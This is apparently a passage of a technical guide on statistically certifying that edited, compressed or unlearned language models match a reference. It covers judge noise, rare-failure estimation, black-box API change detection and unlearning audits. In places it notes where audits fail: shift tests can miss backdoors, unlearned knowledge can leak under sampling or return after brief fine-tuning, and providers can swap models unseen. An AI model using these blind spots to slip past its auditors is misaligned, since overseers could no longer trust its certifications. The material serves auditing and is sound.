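The test, the formula and the need for a declared margin apply to any two models that answer the same prompts. Gained and lost answers also cancel out in cases other than compression. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after further training, and counted lost and gained answers separately. Models trained to follow instructions typically lost some correct answers about culture and general knowledge but gained some in mathematics, and an overall average would partly hide these changes.

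Some of those changes are due to chance. Two models that guess at random between two options will disagree on about half the questions, although neither has learned or forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues subtract the losses and gains that guessing would explain. Their models also sampled answers at random, which adds changes that this correction doesn't remove.

The discordance rates for compression don't apply to edited or unlearned models, so a developer has to measure discordance on the pair of models being compared. A pilot test with 300 prompts is enough for a rough plan. If discordance in the pilot is 12%, the 95% interval extends to nearly 16%, and planning for the upper end requires about 3,400 prompts instead of 2,570.

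Edits may also affect some topics far more than others, as Pope and colleagues found, so the developer may want to claim equivalence within the margin on each of ten topics. Every topic then needs its own full sample. Testing ten topics doesn't increase the risk of a false certificate, because the model has to pass every test, but it makes an equivalent model more likely to fail. If an equivalent model has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% takes about 4,600 prompts per topic at a discordance of 0.12.

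### What judge noise costs

All these numbers assume correct grades. Suppose the true discordance is 0.05, but the judge gives the wrong grade to 5% of answers, independently for each model. On any prompt, there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one of the two grades is wrong. This turns a match into an apparent difference or hides a real one:

observed discordance = 0.05 × 0.905 + 0.95 × 0.095 ≈ 0.136

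Most of the observed discordance now comes from the judge's errors. As before, these errors also multiply real differences by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.90 here, so a true difference of 2 points appears as 1.8. To certify a margin of 2 points, a developer therefore has to test the judge's grades against a margin of 1.8, because a margin of 2 would allow a true difference of 2.2.

| Grades | Discordance | Margin applied to the grades | Items, using 0.842 | Items, using 1.282 |
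|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.05 | 2.0 points | 773 | 1,071 |
| 5% wrong, margin unchanged | 0.136 | 2.0 points | 2,095 | 2,902 |
| 5% wrong, margin rescaled | 0.136 | 1.8 points | 2,586 | 3,582 |

A judge that is right 95% of the time therefore more than triples the number of prompts needed. The increase is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both models' answers, as it often will when the answers are nearly identical. The developer can find the actual increase by measuring discordance from the judge's grades.

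Adding prompts doesn't correct the bias of a judge that treats the two models differently. Suppose 90% of each model's answers are acceptable, but the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the reference's acceptable answers and 6% of the changed model's. This creates a false difference of 0.9 points, nearly half the margin.

The same approach works when the judge scores answers on a scale. The developer replaces √discordance with the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores on each prompt. If that standard deviation is 1.5 points on a ten-point scale and the margin is 0.2 points, the test needs about 480 prompts.

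A developer whose judge labels pairs "same" or "different" needs another kind of test, because the claim is then that the share of differing pairs is below some tolerance. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the tolerance into the rate of reports that such a judge would produce. For a tolerance of 5% and the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95:

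0.05 + (0.80 − 0.05) × 0.05 = 8.75%

The observed rate must be far enough below 8.75% to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If people measured those error rates on 200 differing and 1,000 matching pairs, the method of Feng and colleagues allows at most 69 reports in 1,000. The developer's judge made 80, so the assistant fails, although the corrected estimate of 4% is within the tolerance. The assistant would have an even chance of passing if its true rate were about 2.5%.

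Feng and colleagues also show that if a judge is poor enough, the developer has a better chance of certifying a good model by using only the human labels. Much of the loss in statistical power comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates. In their experiments, every practical method did clearly worse than a test given the exact rates.

### Differences too rare for the sample

An average can stay well within its margin while the changed model occasionally gives a dangerous answer. Suppose people check every pair that the judge reports and find some harmless differences but no dangerous ones. If dangerous differences occur on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 random prompts is (1 − p)^1,000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

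(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts. If the judge catches only 80% of dangerous differences, the limit rises to 0.3% ÷ 0.8, or 0.375%. For an assistant that answers a million prompts a day, that allows up to 3,750 dangerous differences a day.

A difference that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 would affect 100 of those million answers. A sample of 1,000 prompts would miss it about 90% of the time, even with a perfect judge. A 95% chance of detecting it at least once requires about 30,000 prompts, or 37,500 if the judge catches 80% of the cases where it occurs.

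The calculation also requires the prompts to be independent. If the 1,000 prompts are ten paraphrases of each of 100 questions, and each model behaves the same way on every paraphrase of a question, the sample contains only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 3%.

### Beyond the sampled prompts

The limit of 0.3% applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose 1% of the assistant's traffic concerns medicines, so the sample contains about ten such prompts. Finding no dangerous differences in ten prompts is compatible with a rate as high as 26% on that topic. If the true rate is 20% on medicines and zero elsewhere, the overall rate is 0.2%, below the limit. But if prompts about medicines grow to 10% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 2%, even though the model hasn't changed.

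The limit gives even less protection against attackers who search for failures. An attacker who finds one harmful prompt can send it repeatedly, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. Since nobody can try every prompt, the developer has to choose which ones to test.

One way is to take a larger random sample from a topic that matters. If the developer tests 1,000 real prompts about medicines and finds no dangerous differences, the limit for that topic falls from 26% to 0.3%. The developer can then combine topics by weighting each by its share of traffic.

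A developer can also write or search for prompts that seem likely to expose a difference. Any confirmed difference is real, but an unsuccessful search doesn't show how often the models differ on ordinary traffic, because the prompts weren't a random sample of it. Comparing the models' internal features can suggest where to search. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) used this approach with only general text to find side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning, but notes that rare abilities may need extra examples.

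A developer who already knows which failure to look for can estimate its rate without waiting for it to appear. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied failures that fine-tuning had made rare. In one test, a model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing anything through its running time. The model failed if it used an ordinary equality check. Typically, 2,000 samples contained no failures, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but not an estimate of it.

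Their method exaggerates the difference between the models. Let M be the model before fine-tuning and N the model after it. At each step, the software adjusts the log-probability of every possible next token:

log p = log M + α × (log M − log N) + a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the original. Larger values move further away from the fine-tuned model, which makes the failure that fine-tuning suppressed common. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. The method uses the token probabilities of those failures to determine how quickly the failure rate changes with α, then extends that trend back to the real models. For a failure that an edit introduced, a developer could instead use values below −1, which go beyond the edited model.

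The method estimated rates as low as a few in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled samples and a larger number of unlabelled ones. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. The worst underestimate was about eight times too low, which matters for a certificate because an underestimate makes the model look safer than it is. The tests covered only short pieces of code from one eight-billion-parameter model. The method needs both models' token probabilities, and it estimates how often a known failure occurs on a given prompt, so the developer still has to find the prompt.

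## Comparing models without a judge

Statistical tests can compare the outputs of two language models without anyone interpreting them. Researchers developed most of these tests for customers who use a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers over the internet. These customers can't see the model's weights, so a provider could replace the advertised model with a compressed, altered or cheaper one without telling them. A developer can use the same tests to compare a changed model with its reference.

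### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled several answers to each of 25 prompts from two models and measured how alike the answers were. Let K be the average similarity between two independently sampled answers to the same prompt. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is:

MMD = K(reference, reference) + K(changed, changed) − 2 × K(reference, changed)

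If the two models give every answer with the same probability, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, this calculation is the same as the earlier correction for a judge's comparisons of sampled answers, except that a check for identical text replaces the judge.

Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so checking for identical text reveals little in a small sample. Gao and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. This works with fewer samples, but it can miss differences in how tokens combine. Suppose the reference answers "5 mg daily" half the time and "50 mg weekly" the other half, while the changed model answers "50 mg daily" or "5 mg weekly" equally often. If each word is one token, two answers match at two of the three positions on average, whichever models they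 come from. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 0, although the two models never give the same answer.

A permutation test checks whether an MMD above zero could be due to chance. It pools all the answers, then repeatedly reassigns them to the two models at random and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of these reshuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Those services have since changed, so the audit is now mainly of historical interest.

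Another of their results matters more for editing. After they fine-tuned a Llama model with just one pass through 1,000 examples of code, the test could detect the change more than half the time from how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs also report the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain much more information than one sampled token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" as the prompt and ask for one token of output. The values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the server processes other users' requests at the same time. The method therefore repeats the request, typically ten times for each model, and averages the results:

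S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability in the reference − mean log-probability in the changed model|

A permutation test then determines whether S is larger than these fluctuations would explain.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find the smallest change the method could detect. It contains 58 altered copies of each of five models with up to eight billion parameters. Some copies were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to them. The AUC in the table is the chance that an altered copy scores as more different from the original than a second sample from the original does.

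| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods were worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

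### Prompts on which two tokens almost tie

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. B3IT uses "border inputs", which are prompts on which the two most probable next tokens are almost exactly tied.

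A model gives each possible token a score. If only tokens A and B are in contention, with scores a and b, the probability of A at temperature T is:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

Suppose an edit raises A's lead over B by 0.01.

| A's lead before and after the edit | P(A) at T = 1 | P(A) at T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 50% to 50.25% | 50% to 99.995% |
| 1 to 1.01 | 73.1% to 73.3% | 100% to 100% |

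At a temperature of 1, detecting a small edit would take a huge number of samples, whether or not the model's top two tokens were tied. At a very low temperature, the edit is easy to detect if they were tied, because a model that alternated between them now almost always gives one. If one token was already clearly ahead, the low temperature hides the edit completely. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for almost every kind of small change to the weights, sensitivity grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero if the top tokens tie, and falls to zero if they don't.

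Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations on the server can change which token wins a near-tie. B3IT finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one first token. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, it found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

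The simplest version of the test compares the set of first tokens seen from the reference with the set seen later. If either set contains a token that the other lacks, the test reports a change. Suppose the reference alternates evenly between two tokens, and both appear among its 50 samples. If the model hasn't changed, n new samples will all show the same token, and so cause a false alarm, with probability:

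2 × (½)^n

That is 25% for three samples and 0.2% for ten. Chauvin and colleagues took only three new samples for each of five prompts, but they averaged the total variation distance between old and new token frequencies instead of comparing sets. On an extended version of TinyChange, this detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year.

### Identifying a model from one-word answers

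Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers to trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. The answers were far from random. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 all 30 times. Bruckner used ten such tasks in four languages and measured the distance between two models' answer frequencies on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

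The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models' answers. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims about a model's identity and accepted 7.3% of false ones.

This test is designed to tell different models apart, so a model with ten edited facts would probably still pass as its predecessor. But heavier training can obscure a model's origin. An Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than those of any Llama model. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, which limits the method's use on current systems.

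In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use only five prompts, each asking for a choice from a short list, and collect 50 answers to each. A chi-squared test compares the answer frequencies on each prompt, and a formula combines the five p-values into one. In tests with 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the method usually detected when one model had replaced another. An audit cost less than five cents for each of the four models whose costs they reported.

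A customer who can run an authentic copy of the reference model locally can also compare its behaviour with an API's, using the test described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*.

| Test | Access to the model under test | What the reference requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | text | text samples |
| B3IT | text at a very low temperature | text samples on border inputs |
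| One-word answers | text, with reasoning off | text samples |
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities of the first token | log-probabilities of the first token |
| Rank-based uniformity test | text | a copy running locally |

### Detecting a change and judging whether it matters

None of these tests can show whether an edited model still behaves like its reference in the ways that matter. Editing changes the weights, which almost certainly changes some output probabilities. A sensitive enough test will therefore always detect a difference, even if the edit did exactly what the developer intended.

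Miao and colleagues show that their test can reject a model whose weights haven't changed. They added hidden instructions to the model, such as to answer in lowercase or to use a particular data format. With four instructions of this kind, the test rejected DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time.

The size of the difference isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. Some pairs had a large MMD even though both models failed nearly every problem, because one wrote faulty code and the other produced nonsense.

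A judge has the opposite weakness. It can distinguish an important change, such as a different dose, from an unimportant one, such as a different adjective, but it can miss small or rare differences. For example, Kempf and colleagues' judge-based method missed that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. A test of token probabilities would almost certainly have detected that training had changed the model, but could not have identified the assumption.

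Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, come closer to testing what matters. They score each answer for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and test whether the two models' scores differ by more than a tolerance. They set the tolerance by measuring the effect of a change they considered acceptable. For toxicity, they changed the sampling settings of the same Llama model, and for translation they added worked examples to the prompt.

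The test can detect a shift with a few hundred prompts, but passing it doesn't certify equivalence. A pass means only that there wasn't enough evidence of a difference, whereas the two one-sided tests require evidence of equivalence. The method also needs something to score the answers, which may be an LLM judge, and Richter and colleagues warn that the test can miss isolated changes such as backdoors.

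### Using probabilities to choose what the judge reads

A developer who has both models' weights can use their probabilities to find the answers most worth judging. The reference writes an answer to each prompt, and software then runs both models over that same text. At every position, it compares the probabilities P and Q that the reference and the changed model assign to the next token:

KL = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) ÷ Q(token))

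This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Its sum over an answer shows how far the models diverge on that answer, but the largest value at any single token matters too. Suppose the reference gives "5" a probability of 95% and "50" a probability of 5%, and the changed model reverses them. The divergence at that token is about 2.65. A slight change of style that adds 0.01 at each of 300 tokens gives a total of 3, so the two cases would look similar if the developer used only totals.

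The developer should also run the comparison on answers that the changed model writes, with P and Q swapped. Suppose the changed model starts an answer in a new way 5% of the time, while the reference would do so one time in a million. The divergence at that point is about 0.05 in the original direction, but about 0.49 with P and Q swapped.

Kempf and colleagues tried a similar approach, finding the tokens on which two models disagreed most. The differences were mostly in formatting, so the developer may want to remove formatting before ranking the prompts, unless users care about it.

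### Comparing with a harmless change

A divergence is easier to interpret when compared with the divergence caused by a change that should be harmless. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) uses two such controls in its audits of unlearning: a repeat of the original fine-tuning with different random choices, and a routine update that adds 200 new records without removing any. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses data the model hasn't seen to measure the shift caused by training on retained data, then corrects for it.

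For a fine-tuned model, the developer can train a control copy of the reference on ordinary text, with the same number of steps, learning rate and trainable weights. For a method that writes facts directly into the weights, the developer can make the same number of edits to trivial facts in the control. Several controls with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

Suppose the developer measures the divergence on 50,000 ordinary prompts and sets a threshold that the control exceeds on 1% of them, or 500. If the changed model exceeds it on 2,000, then about 1,500 of those are more than harmless training would explain. The judge can read all 2,000 pairs of answers, plus a random 500 from the other 48,000. If people confirm 400 real differences in the first group and five in the second, the estimated rate in ordinary traffic is:

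0.04 × 20% + 0.96 × 1% ≈ 1.8%

Without the weights, the estimate would be 405 out of 2,500, or 16%, because most of the prompts the judge read were chosen for their large divergence. This approach also helps find differences so rare that a random sample of 1,000 would probably miss them. A difference that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 should appear about five times among the 50,000, and the judge will read those cases if their divergence is above the threshold.

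The control shows how much change to expect from training, but not how much is acceptable. When Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on groups of ordinary tasks, its answers became more toxic. One copy became more toxic than a model that someone else had trained to refuse less often. The judge should therefore read the control's answers too.

A small divergence doesn't prove that a model is safe either. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that measuring closeness to a retrained model on prompts used in training can give a model a better score for keeping knowledge it should have lost. The random sample of 500 prompts below the threshold helps show whether the developer's measure misses important differences, but it is too small to rule out rare ones.

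A program can check some answers without a judge, for example by running tests on code, comparing the final numbers in mathematics, or extracting the dose from a medical answer. This avoids a judge's inconsistency, but the program must be able to read the answers. Miao and colleagues use a separate category for answers their software can't interpret. A developer who does the same is less likely to mistake a change of format for a loss of ability.

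## Extra checks for an unlearned model

A developer who has made an assistant unlearn a book series has to show that it now differs from its predecessor on the books but still matches it elsewhere. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, turn this double claim into a measurement that a developer with both models can make. For each answer in the training data, they calculate:

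gap = average over the answer's tokens of (log-probability in the predecessor − log-probability in the unlearned model)

The gap should be large for answers in the forget set and close to zero for answers in the retain set. The score is an AUC, which is the chance that a random answer from the forget set has a larger gap than a random answer from the retain set.

A developer can raise this score directly, as Tiwary and colleagues do. When an unlearning method scores below 0.95, they train the model further to raise the gap on forgotten answers to 6, which makes each token of those answers about 400 times less probable on average. A large gap shows that the model has changed on the right examples, but the model might still give the same facts in other words, or respond with nonsense that a model never trained on the books would not write. To rule out both, the developer needs to know how such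 a model would behave.

### Matching a retrained model

A model retrained without the forget set supplies that standard. Training involves random choices, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models, and the formal definition therefore compares probabilities. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, require the unlearned model to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained one. This means that for every set S of possible models:

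P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

The same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning produces each possible model exactly as often as retraining does. Suppose someone examines a model and guesses which procedure produced it, starting from even odds. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the guess is right at most 52.5% of the time. With ε = 5 and the same δ, it could be right 99.3% of the time, so a guarantee with a large ε is very weak.

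This guarantee covers the weights, and therefore everything the model could output. But it is about a procedure, so it has to be proved, and no judge can confirm it by reading one model's answers.

*Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) offers a looser measure for classifiers. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models to estimate how many queries someone would need to tell them apart. It also warns that the estimate isn't a privacy audit, partly because it is an average over the forget set. One person's data could remain easy to detect even if the average looked good.

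TOFU, a benchmark published by Pratyush Maini and colleagues in 2024, lets a developer produce the retrained model with little compute. It contains 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. The developer fine-tunes a model on all of them and then makes it unlearn, for example, 20 authors. Because the authors don't exist, the base model can't have read about them, so fine-tuning it on only the other 180 produces the retrained model.

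For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU calculates a truth ratio, with all probabilities adjusted for the answers' lengths:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded correct answer

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with their distribution in the retrained one. A high p-value counts as good forgetting, but this makes the common mistake of treating "no significant difference" as equivalence. With 400 forgotten questions (20 authors), a model gets a p-value above 0.05 if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is below about 0.10. With 40 questions (two authors), the gap can be as large as 0.30, so the test is easier to pass. The test also ignores which question produced which ratio, so the unlearned model could differ from the retrained one on every question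 and still pass.

### When unlearning misses its target

Yu and colleagues ask whether local unlearning can achieve retrain equivalence, their term for matching the retrained model. An unlearning method is local if it uses only gradients calculated on the forget set, which describe how small changes to the weights would raise or lower the model's error on that data. Developers like these methods because the computation required doesn't grow with the retain set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the error on the forget set, making the answers in it less probable.

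Yu and colleagues prove that gradient ascent can't reach retrain equivalence from every starting point, even for linear models. They take two models with more weights than training examples and train them on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Each stage keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them, so the order leaves a trace. Both models then unlearn the same forget set. After enough steps t, the average squared distance between their predictions is at least:

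c × (1 + ρ)^(2t), where c and ρ are positive

For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, w, and the forget set contains one example with input 1 and correct output 1. With a step size of 0.05, gradient ascent changes w to w + 0.1 × (w − 1), so each step moves w 10% further from 1. If the two training orders gave weights of 1.1 and 1.2, the difference between them also grows by 10% a step, from 0.1 to about 1.1 after 25 steps and 11.7 after 50.

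When the models have many weights, the proof separates the difference between them into two parts. Gradient ascent amplifies the part that lies along the directions the forget set covers and leaves the other part unchanged. Yu and colleagues show that the amplified part is not zero when the data come from continuous distributions. The two models therefore move apart and can't both stay near the same retrained model, because if each were within a squared distance ε of it, the squared distance between them would be at most 4ε.

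The theorem doesn't establish whether language models diverge in the few steps that developers use. To find out, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: instruction following, facts about TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. They kept the other three stages in the same order and placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last. They then applied the same unlearning to every model. The table gives results for gradient ascent.

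| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 8B: fall in log-probability of refusals | Qwen 14B: fall in log-probability of refusals | Qwen 14B: change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 0.1 | +5.9 points |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.4 | −7.5 points |
| Third | 8.2 | 2.7 | −22.5 points |
| Last | 2.9 | −0.9 | +0.7 points |

When refusal was the last thing the larger Qwen model had learned, "unlearning" it made refusals more probable. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, material was hardest to remove when the model had just learned it. The methods also included NPO (a gentler version of gradient ascent) and a simplified variant of NPO. Two of the Llama models also diverged from sister models that had made nearly identical predictions before unlearning began, so comparing their outputs beforehand would not have predicted the divergence.

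All four versions of a model should match the same retrained model after unlearning, even though their training histories differ. This is because removing the refusal stage leaves the same three stages in the same order. If the unlearned models differ from each other, they therefore can't all be right.

The training order also affected whether forgetting extended to other wordings. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model learned two phrasings of a harmful answer to each of 40 prompts, along with a refusal, and then unlearned one phrasing. Only that phrasing became less probable for four of the six training orders, while both became less probable for the other two.

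Yu and colleagues compared the unlearned models with each other but never trained the retrained model that serves as the target, so they didn't measure how far any unlearned model was from it. They also excluded methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and certified procedures with stronger access to the data or the model. Those methods may still achieve retrain equivalence, though they usually require more resources.

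The obstacle here is that the two models may actually differ, and a perfect judge would detect the difference. This is separate from undecidability, which limits how well an algorithm can recognise sameness. When a developer uses a local method, a verdict of "same" is surprising and needs strong evidence. Success on one model is also weak evidence about another with a different training history, so the developer has to test each unlearned model.

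A match with a retrained model wouldn't prove that the developer unlearned anything. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on different datasets can produce the same model, so a developer could leave a model untouched and claim that retraining would have produced it. They conclude that an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular algorithm. This matters for a legal duty to delete data, but not for a certificate that two models behave alike, which doesn't depend on how the developer made them.

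*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines unlearning as ensuring that nobody can infer from the model's outputs what the forget set contributed beyond the retain set. This definition doesn't involve a retrained model.

### One answer per prompt

A judge can pass a model that has forgotten nothing if it reads only the model's most probable answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found that answers which seemed to have gone often came back when they sampled repeatedly. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

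leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

Each S is 1 if the answer reveals the forgotten fact and 0 if it doesn't, so averaging leak@k over the questions gives the share of questions whose fact leaks at least once in k tries. For each question about 20 forgotten TOFU authors, the researchers sampled 200 answers from a small Llama model, using its full distribution at a temperature of 1. A classifier then decided whether each response implied the true answer.

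| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

A leak often begins when the sampler happens to pick the first token of the forgotten answer, which the model usually avoids. The model then produces the rest with high confidence. Leakage depended more on how many unlikely tokens the sampler allowed than on the temperature. When the sampler could choose only from the top 20% of the probability mass (top-p of 0.2), even a temperature of 1 produced little extra leakage.

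Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that most unlearning is an illusion, but the second row of the table complicates this. The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it "leaked" on 62.2% of the questions, so it must have guessed or the classifier must have made mistakes. In a test on news articles, for example, the retrained model correctly guessed within 64 tries that route 669 would replace bus route 666. Compared with the retrained model, NPO leaks too much at every sample size. BLUR-NPO leaks slightly too little, and RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues designed to minimise this score, leaks far too little to pass for a model that never saw the authors.

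Scoring errors accumulate too. If a judge wrongly reports a leak in 0.5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, then with 128 answers per question it will report at least one leak for 47% of the questions, even if the model has forgotten everything.

The developer can address this by sampling many answers and comparing the whole leakage curve with the retrained model's. If no retrained model exists, the developer can estimate how often lucky guesses and false alarms occur by asking similar questions about invented books, with answers made up in advance.

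### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can stop stating a fact but still supply everything needed to work it out. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, made two models with seven and eight billion parameters unlearn 200 facts each from a large public database. They then asked each unlearned model about related facts, following chains of up to three links, and kept those it affirmed with reasonable confidence. They gave only these facts to a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they implied the forgotten one. They checked its ratings against those of three PhD students.

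One model was made to unlearn the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It became much less certain of this when asked directly, but it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owned Brookfield Place. Together, these two facts make it a good guess that the firm designed the building, though they don't prove it.

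The effectiveness score is the average share by which unlearning reduced the judge's rating, so 1 means nothing remained to infer and 0 means unlearning had no effect. In most settings, counting related facts lowered the score by at least 20%. With one version of NPO on the Llama model, the score fell from 0.18 to 0.01. Another method, NegGrad+, kept a score of 0.90 in one setting, but only by damaging the surrounding knowledge so much that just 17.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

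If a user can infer a removed fact from the unlearned model's other answers, whether that counts as a failure depends on what the developer promised. When the related facts come from the retain set, a retrained model would know them too and allow the same inference, so the unlearned model would match its reference. But if the developer promised that nobody could recover a person's address from the model, releasing either model would break that promise.

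The developer therefore has to decide whether to claim that the unlearned model's answers don't reveal the fact, or only that the model matches the retrained one. To test the first, stronger claim, the prompt set should include indirect questions, and the judge should read the answers together, because no single answer reveals the fact. To test the second, the developer should put the same questions to both models.

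### Refusals and nonsense

Judges may also mistake a broken or evasive model for one that has forgotten. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model unlearned with NPO on hazardous biology questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 26%, about the level of guessing, however many times they sampled. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. Its free-form answers were gibberish, which the judge scored as no leakage.

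A refusal is easier to defend than gibberish, but it can also be the wrong answer. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, argue that an unlearned model should refuse only where a model trained on the retain set alone would refuse. They prove a simple lower bound on the damage. Let r be the probability that the retrained model gives one of the answers that unlearning suppresses, and a the probability that the unlearned model still gives one. If a is smaller than r, the total variation distance between the two models on that prompt is at least:

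r − a

Suppose the retain set includes news articles about the book series, and a retrained assistant would name the series' author 60% of the time. If the unlearned assistant does so only 5% of the time, the distance between the two is at least 0.55. Someone who saw a single answer could then tell which assistant wrote it at least 77.5% of the time. A judge checking only for leaks would still rate the unlearned assistant higher.

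The judge should therefore sort answers into categories, such as correct, wrong but plausible, refusal and nonsense, so that the developer can compare the share in each with the retrained model's. Even nonsense needs this comparison, because the retrained model can produce it too. Its most probable answer to the bus question was a string of codes followed by "Northern Ireland" and "Scotland", while BLUR-NPO's began "Glory be to God, our creator". Neither answer revealed the route number, but a user wouldn't want either one.

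Strange answers can also reveal to outsiders what the developer deleted. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, checking whether the model forgot, whether it kept its other knowledge, whether the developer could see the gap between models, and whether outsiders could recognise the forgotten material from unusual answers. No method passed all four checks, and only one preserved enough of the model's other knowledge.

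### What the weights still contain

A relearning test can detect information that remains in the unlearned model but doesn't appear in its outputs. The tester briefly fine-tunes the model on a small part of the forgotten material, or on related text, and checks whether the rest comes back. If it comes back much faster than a model never trained on the material could learn it, unlearning hid the information rather than removing it.

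Bruce Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that a few steps of fine-tuning could undo current unlearning methods. This was true even of a model they had trained to imitate another model that had never seen the unwanted data. It answered like a model without that knowledge, but its weights still made relearning easy. By contrast, when they trained a randomly initialised student on an unlearned model's outputs, much of the unwanted ability did not carry over. In the same year, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data that excluded a hazardous subject. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about that subject.

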